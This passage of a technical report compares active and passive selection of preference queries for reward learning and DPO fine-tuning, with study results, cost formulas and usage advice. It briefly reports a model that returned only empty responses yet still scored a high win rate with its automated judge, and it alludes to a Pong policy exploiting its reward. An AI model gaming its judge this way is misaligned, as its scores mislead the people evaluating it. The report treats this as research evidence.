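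The two rules that select for large gaps in quality did much better. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. The passive rule in the last row always pairs a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model with one from a 32-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It gave the best fine-tuning result without any labels, which suggests that most of the active rules' gain has little to do with uncertainty. But it failed for the reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, so the active rules are more versatile.

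Active querying reduced the data needed by less when the aim was to learn the reward, as it is for the loop in this report. The best methods needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset of about 60,000, a factor of 1.5.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit from active querying when all the responses came from the model being trained. The study used online DPO, in which the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge labels selected pairs, and the model learns from those labels before writing more. Random and active selection were given the same number of labels and training steps. Random selection picked pairs uniformly. Active selection first picked the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward.

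The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, using models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and several automated judges. The next table gives the harmlessness results with GPT-5-mini as the judge, averaged over three runs. Win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won against its starting version. Capability is the average change in accuracy on seven general benchmarks, in percentage points.

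| Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability, random | Capability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Gemma, 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 | +0.79 |

Random selection had the higher win rate for all three models, while active selection was slightly better for general capability. Across the twelve combinations of judge and model on the harmlessness task, each method had the higher average win rate six times.

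Active selection was more useful where training was unstable. With a weak reward model as the judge, random selection lowered Gemma's capability by 12 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for active selection. The random runs had a standard deviation of 14 points, which indicates that some collapsed and others did not. Oh and colleagues conclude that the stabilising effect never led to meaningful gains in win rate, although in this case the active method won 97% of comparisons on average and the random one 79%. But win rates are hard to trust in such runs. One Gemma model that had learned to return only empty responses still had a win rate above 70%.

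This is good evidence against the rule Oh and colleagues tested, but weaker evidence against active querying in general. They acknowledge that they tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters. The rule has no posterior over rewards. Unpredictable wording is not the same as uncertainty about what people prefer, and the program can already predict the label of a pair with a large estimated difference. The rule resembles DeltaUCB in looking for large gaps, but it gained little, probably because responses from a single model differ less in quality than responses from 30 models of very different sizes.

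*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares sampling strategies at different annotation budgets and reports a result more favourable to active querying. With few labels, random sampling often produced redundant comparisons, and adaptive strategies were significantly more efficient. This is consistent with the robot experiments, where active selection matters most when each person answers only a few dozen questions.

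None of these language-model experiments had people answer questions selected during training. Unlike people, automated judges can label huge numbers of pairs without getting tired or bored, so active querying may work better or worse with people than these results suggest.

### What active querying takes in return

**Waiting.** Suppose an answer takes t seconds and active selection adds a wait of s seconds. If random selection needs r times as many questions, active selection saves the person time only when

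r > 1 + s/t.

If each answer takes 20 seconds, active querying saves time only when r exceeds 3.25 with the 45-second wait in Palan and colleagues' study, or 1.15 with a three-second wait. In Park and Collins's setting, where a question takes two minutes and r is 2.3, the person could wait more than two and a half minutes before each question and still finish sooner than with passive collection.

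**Computation.** Passive collection needs only one sampler run, after the last answer. For a linear reward this saves little time, because running the sampler after every answer is also fast. The difference is larger for language models. Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds per round of selection and training with their active method and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time is hard to justify when an automated judge provides cheap labels. But it is under three minutes per round on one processor, and if people were labelling a batch of 64 comparisons in each round, their pay would probably be many times the extra computing cost.

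Suppose 1,000 random questions are as informative as 270 active ones, each answer takes 20 seconds, and 20 people with similar preferences are available. Working in parallel, they can answer the random questions in about 17 minutes. Asking the active questions one at a time, with a three-second wait before each, takes about 104 minutes, but people spend only 1.5 hours answering in total, compared with 5.6 hours for the random questions. The better choice depends on whether the project is short of time or of money for annotators. Asking actively chosen questions in batches, as in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, is a compromise.

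Actively collected data can be hard to reuse because the program chooses questions for one model in one state of uncertainty, and another model may need different ones. *ActiveDPO* compares two language models that started as the same Gemma model but had different earlier training. Of the three preference datasets used to fine-tune each model, the best for one was the worst for the other. A broad random sample is safer if several future models will learn from the same answers. For instance, an active program whose model includes only speed and clearance won't choose questions to test motor noise, so its data may be of little use once somebody adds that feature.

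**Sampling bias.** Choosing questions actively does not bias a correct model, but it can make a wrong model's errors worse. Passive data can also mislead, because a random sample represents only the pool it came from. The endless rallies in Pong are an example of what can happen when the policy moves outside that pool.

**Harder questions.** Information gain favours easy questions early on, when the plausible weight vectors still disagree strongly. This changes as the posterior narrows. For a narrow posterior, the information gain in bits is approximately

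p(1 − p) · ψᵀΣψ / (2 ln 2),

where Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. For a given amount of uncertainty about w·ψ, this is largest at p = ½, so the program increasingly asks about trajectories that look quite different but are equally good to the person. In the two-feature example, someone answering random questions picks the worse trajectory about 11% of the time. The ideal late question has no worse trajectory, and the answer is a coin toss. A long active session can therefore become frustrating even with a well-designed acquisition function. If the person becomes careless as a result, the saving shrinks, because the formula assumes that their consistency stays the same.

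### When to use which

Active querying is most useful when one person has to teach a robot their own preferences in a few dozen answers. That person's time is the scarce resource, no other annotators are waiting for queries, and nobody else needs the data. Active querying works best if the features are well chosen and the person answers consistently. It also helps when the important situations are rare in the pool, as near-collisions are in ordinary driving.

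Passive collection is the better choice when many annotators are available at once, when their answers are very noisy, or when several models will share the data. It is also a sensible start when nobody knows which features matter, because randomly chosen questions are not steered away from a missing feature, so the answers can reveal it. If the policy changes during training, the pairs should come from its recent behaviour even if the program picks them at random.

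The program can also estimate the advantage during a session by computing the information gain of, for example, 1,000 random pairs and comparing the average with the highest score. If the average is 0.2 bits and the best pair scores 0.5, the next active question gives about as much information as two and a half random ones. The program should rescore the best pair with a separate set of posterior samples, because the highest of 1,000 noisy estimates is usually too high. When the ratio of best to average falls close to 1 + s/t, selection no longer saves the person time, and the program can switch to random questions, which need no waiting.
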